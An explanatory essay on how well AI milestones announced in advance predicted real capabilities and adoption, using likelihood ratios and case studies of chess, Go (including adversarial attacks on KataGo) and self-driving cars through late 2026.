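# How well AI milestones declared in advance predicted real capabilities and their use

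## What a signpost is and how to judge its record

Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and forecasters have said in advance that particular achievements by a machine would show that something larger in artificial intelligence (AI) was close. Some of these achievements came early. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, about ten years before many specialists thought a machine would. Self-driving cars came late, and most drivers still steer for themselves years after the dates their makers had promised. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without the general reasoning that many people had thought chess required.

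A signpost is an achievement that someone has publicly named in advance as a sign that a larger capability or effect, called its target, is near. The word comes from planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book for military and business planners, Dewar used it for an event or threshold that shows that an assumption behind a plan has failed or is about to fail, and that the planners need to act. For example, a couple who book a table on a restaurant patio are assuming dry weather. A forecast of rain that morning is their signpost, and it is useful because they can still move the dinner indoors.

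Some writers on AI say "canary" instead of "signpost", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone tied each canary to a particular outcome, such as human-level AI or the automation of one sector of work, and distinguished canaries from general markers of progress. Signposts also need to be tied to a particular outcome, because a rising test score can't be judged right or wrong as a warning if nobody has said what it warns of.

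### Five dates

Several events happen between the naming of a signpost and everyday use of the capability it was meant to indicate. News reports tend to treat these events as one, but we can distinguish them by recording five dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Declared | Someone publicly names the achievement as a sign of something larger |
| Demonstrated | A system does the task once or a few times, under conditions its makers chose |
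| Benchmark passed | A system reaches the required level on a benchmark, a fixed test whose score lets people compare systems with each other and with humans |
| First paid use | Ordinary customers pay for the capability or rely on it, without its makers supervising each case |
| Broad use | The capability handles at least a tenth of the activity in a field, or at least half of the field's practitioners use it |

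A demonstration proves that the task is possible, but it does not show how often the system fails when someone else picks the conditions. In a benchmark, someone other than the system's makers picks the conditions, but the result covers only those conditions. The clause about supervision matters for first paid use because a self-driving taxi with an engineer behind the wheel is still a demonstration, even if the passenger pays a fare. The thresholds of a tenth and a half in the last row are conventions, and stricter ones would make every date of broad use later.

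The dates do not have to come in this order. For example, people paid for machine translation long before any system matched a human translator on a test. If an event has not happened, its date stays blank.

A gap is the time between two of the dates, and it means little unless we know which two. "It took twenty years" could describe the time from declaration to demonstration or from benchmark to broad use, and a government planning for job losses would draw quite different lessons from each.

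### Feasible and in use

Expert forecasts are often about when a task will become feasible, which is not one of the five dates. The standard definition of "feasible" comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which surveyed machine learning researchers about a list of tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to. Respondents were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption" when forecasting the most ambitious target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

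One item on the list was telephone banking as good as a human operator's, with no more annoyance to the customer. By this definition, it could become feasible before any laboratory had built such a system, and so before any bank had bought one or any customer had used one. Feasibility is also hard to check, because it is a claim about what a laboratory could have done. Levermore (2023), scoring the survey's milestones some years later, had to rely on personal judgement of whether each had become feasible.

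Use is easier to track than capability, through sales, customer numbers and surveys of working practice. But use also depends on price, law, habit and demand, so slow adoption is poor evidence that the capability was missing. Cremer and Whittlestone make the same distinction, defining human-level AI by its ability to do the work, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide the same progression into three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters products and workflows. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be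 right.

How long the stages take is much less certain. Sarma and colleagues cite American factories, where productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, and ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. These figures measure different intervals. The ChatGPT figure covers only the time from launch to people trying it, so productivity gains could still take a long time to follow.

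The stage to watch depends on the concern. A government concerned with security has reason to act once a dangerous capability exists, because it can do harm even when very few people have it. A government concerned with employment can wait for evidence that a capability is being used.

### Was the date right, and did it mean anything?

People who look back at a milestone often ask whether experts correctly predicted when it would be reached. A separate question is whether reaching it provided any information about the target. A milestone can do well on one question and badly on the other.

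Weather forecasters have long used a similar distinction. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, separates the quality of a forecast (how well it matched what happened) from its value (whether it helped anyone make a decision). It gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value.

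Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions for that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the best score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which human experts' level is set at 1, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains some of the error. When Epoch AI redid the estimate with a corrected figure and the highest growth rate in the range many respondents had used, it still got only $19.2 billion.

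So respondents forecast test scores very well but customer spending poorly. The results also did not settle the larger argument over when AI will overtake people, since respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, two people can predict the same scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. For example, RE-Bench problems give quick, clean feedback, which real AI research mostly does not, so a high score on them does not show that AI can automate that research.

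A milestone can also be a useful warning even when the forecast for it was wrong. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasters expected a best score of 62% and the actual best was 82%, their worst miss on a benchmark. In the same year, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. Someone who believed the forecast but treated a rising Cybench score as a warning would have been badly wrong about the score and right to worry. This is only one case, and the rating is a company's judgement about much the same skill, so it proves little about Cybench as a signpost. It does show why arriving early doesn't make Go a good signpost, and why arriving late doesn't make self-driving cars a bad one.

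### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signpost indicates that its target is near. It is the probability of seeing the signpost if the target is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if the target is not near.

likelihood ratio = P(signpost reached, if the target is near) ÷ P(signpost reached, if the target is not near)

"Near" has to mean a fixed period, such as ten years, or neither probability is defined. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret medical tests, and intelligence analysts have used it for warnings of war. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* calls evidence diagnostic when its chance of appearing depends on which hypothesis is true, for instance on whether war is imminent. In the paper's procedure, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, and a computer kept the running odds.

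The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If a forecaster gives a target a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. If a system then reaches a signpost with a likelihood ratio of 3, the new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 20%, however impressive the achievement.

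The absence of a signpost is also evidence about whether the target is near. Suppose the ratio of 3 came from a 60% chance of seeing the signpost by a certain date if the target is near and a 20% chance if it is not. The chances of not seeing it are then 40% and 80%, a ratio of 0.5. If the date passes with no signpost, the odds that the target is near fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the probability falls from 20% to about 11%.

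A ratio drops towards 1 when the signpost can be reached without getting close to the target. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog essay from Second Thoughts, gives the example of chess, which machines could play well using mechanical search and some rules of thumb for rating positions. Another example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program named Racter. Anyone who had chosen "a machine publishes a book" as the signpost for machine authorship would have had to declare it reached, although the book probably found a publisher only because a computer wrote it.

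People tend to overlook such shortcuts because they estimate the ratio from other people. A human who plays strong chess or passes a bar exam has usually learned a lot of other things along the way. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, a longer and earlier version of the same essay, attributes the problem to the fact that a substitute test may track the real question in humans but not in machines.

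### False alarms, misses and lead time

A false alarm occurs when a signpost is reached but its target does not follow in the expected period. A miss occurs when a target arrives before its signpost or without one. Lead time is the time between reaching the signpost and the target's arrival, and a signpost with no lead time is useless as a warning even if it is never wrong. One example is AI replacing people in some occupation, which *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* classes as a trailing indicator because employers are slow to make such a change.

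A single false alarm is weak evidence against a signpost. In the worked example, the ratio of 3 raised the probability to 43%, so the target would still fail to arrive on time in 57% of such cases. A useful signpost can therefore be wrong more often than right. A single success doesn't show that a signpost is useful either, so judging one requires counting its successes and false alarms over many cases.

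The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates the counting with an invented year of rain forecasts. Rain fell on 105 days, and the forecasters had predicted it on 82 of them, or 78%. They had also wrongly predicted rain on 38 of the 260 dry days, or 15%. Dividing the unrounded rates gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. The chance of rain on any given day was 29%, rising to 68% when rain was forecast.

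The calculation depends on the 222 days when nobody predicted rain and none fell. AI has no comparable record of years when nothing was predicted and nothing happened, and there is no agreement on how serious each kind of error is. The meteorologists note that when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be right to warn too often. For the same reason, a government might reasonably accept more false alarms from a signpost for dangerous capabilities than an investor would.

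### Few cases, and famous ones

The seven cases here are board games, driving, translation, radiology, the bar exam, mathematics contests and software tasks, which are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. If four of the seven were false alarms, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying false-alarm rate would be about 18% to 90%. The cases can still disprove a general claim, such as that broad use always follows soon after a benchmark, and they can show how a particular signpost went wrong.

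The seven signposts are also not a random sample. They became famous, often because they made good contests with a clear winner, and machines are most likely to find shortcuts in that kind of contest. This probably makes signposts in general look worse than they are. Forgotten declarations have the opposite effect, because nobody goes back to count the ones that came to nothing. Popularity is also a doubtful guide to how informative a signpost is. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found popular forecasting questions about AI much less informative than purpose-made ones, though they relied on ratings from only eight forecasters.

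The original wording also causes trouble, because most people who declared a signpost left no resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a milestone counts as reached. Programs have been "passing" the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, since the 1960s. Second Thoughts attributes this mainly to unqualified judges. Strict criteria cause a different problem. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to narrow "human-level AI" to something they can verify, and that the narrower version is easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates too early.

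Hindsight also makes it harder to judge a signpost fairly. Everyone now knows that search was enough for chess, and it is easy to forget that this was an open question when people chose chess as a test of reasoning. A fair judgment uses the ratio that an informed person could have given when the signpost was declared, but for most of the famous signposts nobody wrote that ratio down.

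## Chess and Go

Computer scientists treated chess as a test of machine thought almost from the start of their field. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, admitting in 1949 that computer chess was "of no practical importance". Shannon hoped it would help researchers make progress on more significant problems. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written their own chess program, made the stronger claim that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to "the core of human intellectual endeavor".

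Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Simon had delivered the text as a banquet speech to operations researchers in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their broader forecast that, in "a visible future", machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

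Simon's forecast of ten years was much too short. In 1968 David Levy, a chess master, bet that no computer would beat him in the next decade, and he won the bet. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Opinion shifted in 1989, when two machines from Carnegie Mellon University beat respected grandmasters, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in a rematch that ended on 11 May 1997, almost forty years after Simon's speech. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), Simon called his forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

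In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, which he thought impossible. Deep Blue could do none of this when it beat him, and Hoekenga noted that no other computer could ten years later. Winning at chess therefore did not predict these wider abilities, at least over that decade.

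### Why search worked for chess and not for Go

A program that plays by search lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on down to some fixed depth. It scores every position at that depth. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, until it has a score for each move it could make now. It plays the move with the highest score.

Searching ahead works when the number of moves is manageable and positions can be scored quickly, as in chess. George Johnson explained the arithmetic in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, published in The New York Times in 1997, eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn on average, so looking 14 moves ahead, seven by each side, produces 35¹⁴ outcomes, or more than a billion trillion. Programmers had learned to discard most of these lines unexamined, which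 left 50 or 60 billion. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could examine these in four or five minutes. To score a position, it could add up the values of the pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen), then adjust for where they stood and how safe the king was.

People play chess quite differently from machines. Hoekenga describes experiments from 1938 in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. Grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but they went straight to the good ones. It was reasonable to suppose that a machine would need similar judgement, especially after Shannon considered searching every line in 1950 and rejected it as too slow. Faster hardware removed that obstacle. Success at chess therefore became weaker evidence of such judgement over the decades,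 although the milestone had not changed, and by 1989 an informed observer could see that the strongest machines were approaching it by calculation.

Johnson's article replaced chess as the milestone with Go, where calculation did not work. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, so looking 14 moves ahead produces about 40 billion times as many outcomes as in chess. Even after discarding most of them, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to choose one move.

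It would also have gained little from the effort, because nobody had a formula for scoring the positions at the end. All stones are worth the same, and no single loss decides the game. Territory counts for little mid-game, since one more stone can turn a large enclosure into a captured one. Strong players judge a position by recognising whether each group of stones is "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead" (beyond saving), and Johnson called learning to sense this crucial. Programmers had tried to encode such knowledge by hand, and David Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, held about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told Johnson that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

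Hut guessed that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Johnson wrote that when a computer defeated a human champion, it would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Go was a more careful choice of milestone than chess, because the brute-force search that had worked for chess did not work for Go. But the choice still assumed that a machine could not acquire a feel for Go without also acquiring many other abilities.

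### How AlphaGo won

DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to narrow the choice of moves and another to score positions. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the system's components, most of which would be familiar to students in Dean's reinforcement learning class at Cornell.

The policy network estimates how likely each move is in a given position. DeepMind first trained it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. Playing without search, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an ordinary Go program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. DeepMind then had a copy play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. The improved network beat Pachi 85% of the time.

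The value network supplies the score that Go programs had lacked. Ideally, the score would be the chance of winning against a perfect opponent, but there is no way to collect data on that, so DeepMind used the improved policy's chance of winning against itself. It generated another 30 million games of self-play, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had used since the 2000s. The search follows one line of play at a time from the current position, favouring moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The imitation network guides the choice of moves, so the search spends almost no time on most of the 200 or so available. At the end of the line, the value network scores the new position. From some positions, a faster and cruder policy also plays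 the game out, which gives a second estimate of the chance of winning. These estimates update the scores of the moves that led there, and the search starts again from the current position.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, less than nineteen years after Hut suggested it could take a hundred. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because the imitation network put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was only calculating probabilities, but the move changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative. Kasparov had reacted similarly in 1997, when Deep Blue declined a pawn he had offered as bait and he suspected a human was helping. In a documentary about the match, a DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean broadly agrees, because AlphaGo combined existing methods at very large scale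 and with careful engineering.

### Two retractions

Johnson returned to the subject in *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (The New York Times, April 2016). Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction". Johnson quoted his 1997 sentence about AI becoming as good as the real thing and added, "That doesn't seem so true anymore". The forecast had put a machine's win much too late and, in Johnson's view, had overestimated what else a winning machine would be able to do.

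Johnson had learned something relevant since 1997, namely how the machine played, so he was not simply moving the goalposts, as people often do once a machine reaches them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist he interviewed, pointed out that AlphaGo recognised patterns on Go boards and nothing else. It played Go at a champion's level but could not generalise even to a similar game with different rules, and it needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few.

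Mitchell was right about the program, but the method proved much more general. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play, without human games. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in 2018. MuZero extended it to Atari video games in 2020 without being given the rules. Each game still required separate training, so a network trained on chess could not play Go.

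### The groups that Go programs misjudge

Later experiments showed that even the skill at Go was narrower than the match results suggested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at settings stronger than any human player.

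The attacking program won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. The attacker was otherwise a weak player that amateurs could beat easily. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions for every move, the attacker won 72% of games. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the technique and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

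KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the result in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that a retrained attacker could still win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with a great deal of search. They also tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games at a moderate level of search. In the second, they used a different type of neural network, which ring attacks also beat.

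The weakness is in the skill that Johnson singled out in 1997. KataGo misjudges whether a ring-shaped group is alive or dead, a skill that a novice can learn from a short explanation. So a program can beat every human champion without having learned life and death as generally as an amateur has. The match results remain valid evidence about ordinary play, but a match against a champion could not have revealed this weakness, because champions try to play good moves and these positions arise from strange ones.

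### How much descended from AlphaGo

Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, takes a much more favourable view of Go as a sign of later progress. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, he credits AlphaGo with heralding the modern era of AI. He lists what followed, including AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. More than 3 million researchers use the AlphaFold database, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold came out of AlphaGo, the Go match was a sign, four years in advance, of one of the most useful things AI has done.

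The technical link is weak, however. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and it uses neither self-play nor a search through a tree of moves. Dean, who describes AlphaGo's legacy in some detail, does not think AlphaFold inherited its concepts. Hassabis mostly describes the connection as one of confidence, saying that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for science. That may well be true, and it matters for the history of DeepMind, but a company can gain confidence from any striking success, so it is little evidence about Go in particular.

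AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, has a much better claim to descend from AlphaGo, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It searches for proofs in a formal language, where each step is like a move and a proof checker takes the place of the rules of Go. It combines AlphaZero's learning and search methods with language models. Dean accepts that AlphaProof descends from AlphaGo, and says the same of AlphaTensor (faster ways to multiply matrices), AlphaDev (sorting routines) and AlphaChip (chip layout). She puts the improvements from such specialised systems at 5% to 30%. MuZero's more general approach improved YouTube's video compression by about 4%.

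The other claims fall somewhere in between. Hassabis likens AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms by generating and testing code, to AlphaGo searching for the best move. The analogy is fair, but programs were searching for good solutions long before AlphaGo, and Dean does not count AlphaEvolve as a successor. Hassabis also writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Outsiders can't assess this claim without knowing which techniques they are and how much they contribute.

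AlphaGo's clearest descendants all work on problems with exact rules and an automatic way to score the result. Go was therefore a good early sign of what one method could do. It showed that learned intuition and search could together master a space of possibilities too large for search alone, and people who took that lesson had several years' notice of what the method would do in mathematics and chip design. But the people who declared Go a milestone in advance had expected it to signal something else. Crediting Go with predicting these later successes means choosing the prediction after seeing the results, and almost any milestone would look accurate by that standard.

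The Go match had some value as a sign of general capability, though less than Johnson first thought. He gave no deadline, so it is hard to say whether the match was a false alarm. Within ten years, general-purpose models were doing a great deal of intellectual work that had seemed remote in 2016. Much of that ability came from learning from enormous amounts of text, which AlphaGo did not do. But like AlphaGo, these models relied on deep neural networks trained at very large scale, and sceptics of such networks had good reason to reconsider in March 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni probably goes too far in denying that wins at games are warning signs at all.

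Go was a poor predictor of practical use. Beating Lee Sedol gave a company little it could sell, and the 4% saving at YouTube came about six years after the match.

### What changed for players

Professional players, the people most directly affected, kept their profession and began using the programs as training partners. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, writes in the essay *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that free superhuman programs have been widely available since 2017, with displays that let players study the program's choices. In chess, ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the basis of all modern engines.

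It is less clear whether training with AI has made people better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that professional Go players made better and more original decisions after superhuman programs appeared. TuesdayBornWhale, who uses AI for practice and for reviewing games, thinks the same data show a minimal effect on human performance. In other fields too, a tool can become a normal part of practice well before anyone can show that it improves the work.

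People can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the handicap put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Even so, most observers had expected him to lose the match, and his strategy was to avoid fights and protect his lead.

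In the dates below, a match against a champion counts as both demonstration and benchmark, because these games had no separate test. Use means use by players for practice and analysis. For chess, the date of first paid use is the latest possible one, December 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program on general sale, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. For Go, the date of first paid use is the year players could first rely on free superhuman programs. The dates of broad use are rough estimates and refer to professionals.

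| Date | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | November 1957 | July 1997 |
| Demonstrated | May 1997 | March 2016 |
| Benchmark passed | May 1997 | March 2016 |
| First paid use | By December 2006 | 2017 |
| Broad use | 2000s (estimate) | About 2020 (estimate) |

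## Self-driving cars

In October 2000 the US Congress passed a defence act that set the armed forces a goal of making one third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The act referred to remote control, so the vehicles did not have to drive themselves. But remote control still requires a human driver, and it fails when the radio link does. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, wanted vehicles that needed no driver at all, and it offered a cash prize to the first team whose vehicle could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert on its own.

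No vehicle finished the first race, in March 2004. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 of the 142 miles before getting stuck. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours. Stanley's lasers could identify drivable ground only at short range, so its software used that ground to learn what drivable ground looked like on camera. The camera's range was much longer, which allowed the car to go faster.

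The third race, in November 2007, took place on a closed air base in California. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles, obeying traffic law and sharing the road with one another and with human-driven cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished.

In under four years, the best machines had gone from driving 7 miles in empty desert to driving 60 miles in traffic. The Army did not come close to meeting its goal, though an observer in 2007 might reasonably have expected it to. According to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult. Unmanned vehicles had been useful for a few jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. The races wrongly suggested that the goal DARPA ran them to serve was within reach. They had much more effect on civilian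 cars, because Google hired several of the leading engineers.

### Promises with dates

Google started its project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team. By October 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years.

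Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. His forecast was fairly good by the standards of the field. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project after Thrun, had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence.

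Carmakers' forecasts were less accurate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a chart of 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had fallen due by the end of 2025, some seven years earlier, and that none had come true even by then. Brooks is a strict judge, but the executives mostly meant cars that private buyers could own and send anywhere, and nobody was selling those.

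Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the best-known forecasts. Brooks listed the early ones in a blog post of May 2019.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2015: "complete autonomy" by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Not by either date |
| 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Not by 2017, nor by May 2019 |
| 2017: people can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Not by 2019 |
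| 2019: a million Teslas in 2020 that need no attention from anyone | None in 2020 |
| 2026: driverless Teslas work "everywhere on Earth" in 2027 | Open |

In the latest forecast, on 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving would work everywhere, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. He added that availability would depend on regulators, as trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports. That caveat leaves no usable criteria for judging the forecast, because Tesla could claim that the software works in countries where regulators don't allow it, and almost nobody could check.

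In all five forecasts, Musk predicted success within one or two years, whatever the state of the technology at the time. He is therefore about as likely to make such a forecast when the technology is far from ready as when it is close, so another one in 2026 should barely change anyone's estimate for 2027. Tesla's service on the road is much better evidence, and it has grown a good deal in the past year.

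### Why a finished course proved so little

In 1987, long before DARPA's races, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on an autobahn near Munich. Brooks, who was in the audience, called the demonstration monumental, but pointed out that performance in average cases does not show how a car will perform in unusual ones, and that the unusual ones were holding up deployment.

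The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than people, n has to be large enough that cars as deadly as people would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

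e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance, and they would have to do it without a death. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were in fact safer than human drivers.

A car a hundred times as deadly as a human driver would have a 99.99% chance of driving Stanley's 132 miles without killing anyone. Stanley's finish was therefore almost no evidence that it was as safe as a person rather than a hundred times worse (a likelihood ratio of about 1.0001). Google's 140,000 miles were only slightly better evidence, since the same car would have an 86% chance of covering them without a death, and Google's cars had people on board to prevent one. The races did show that a machine could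 find its way along a road, which many people had doubted after 2004, but they were too short to show how often it would make a fatal mistake.

Engineers cannot list every rare event beforehand. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then pulled over to the side of the road. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but she was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

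California suspended Cruise's permits that month. Cruise had been the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. Brooks writes that Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems, including this crash, and the damage to its reputation probably mattered as much as the crash did. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and ended it permanently in December 2024.

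A fleet can also fail all at once, which human drivers seldom do. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person in a control centre to confirm. The cars met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. Cars waiting at junctions blocked them and added to the traffic until Waymo paused the service. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, when only a few cars needed help at once.

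### Safety evidence from paying service

A company that carries passengers every day accumulates miles far faster than a test programme. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. At that pace, it would cover the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation in about two years in California alone. But the calculation assumes a constant rate of deaths, and Waymo keeps changing its software and territory, so miles from two years ago are weaker evidence about today's cars.

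Injury rates can be compared sooner than death rates because injuries are much more common. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities and found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. People often don't report minor crashes, which makes comparisons of them unreliable, but few serious injuries go unrecorded. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the reduction is large enough that some of it would remain even if the human figures were off by a fair amount.

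The Californian data suggest the same, though they include no comparison with human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact. That was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters available.

Tesla's evidence is thinner. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports the company's claim that its taxis have driven more than 10 million miles without a driver, and Musk's statement that he knew of "zero injuries". A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have about a one in three chance of covering 10 million miles without killing anyone, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety. The absence of injuries would be stronger evidence, because crashes injure dozens of people for every one they kill, but nobody outside Tesla has audited the figure.

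### The services in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American competitors. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas (The Last Driver License Holder, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026) and gives more than 500,000 rides a week (trend.at). It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its intermediate goal is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

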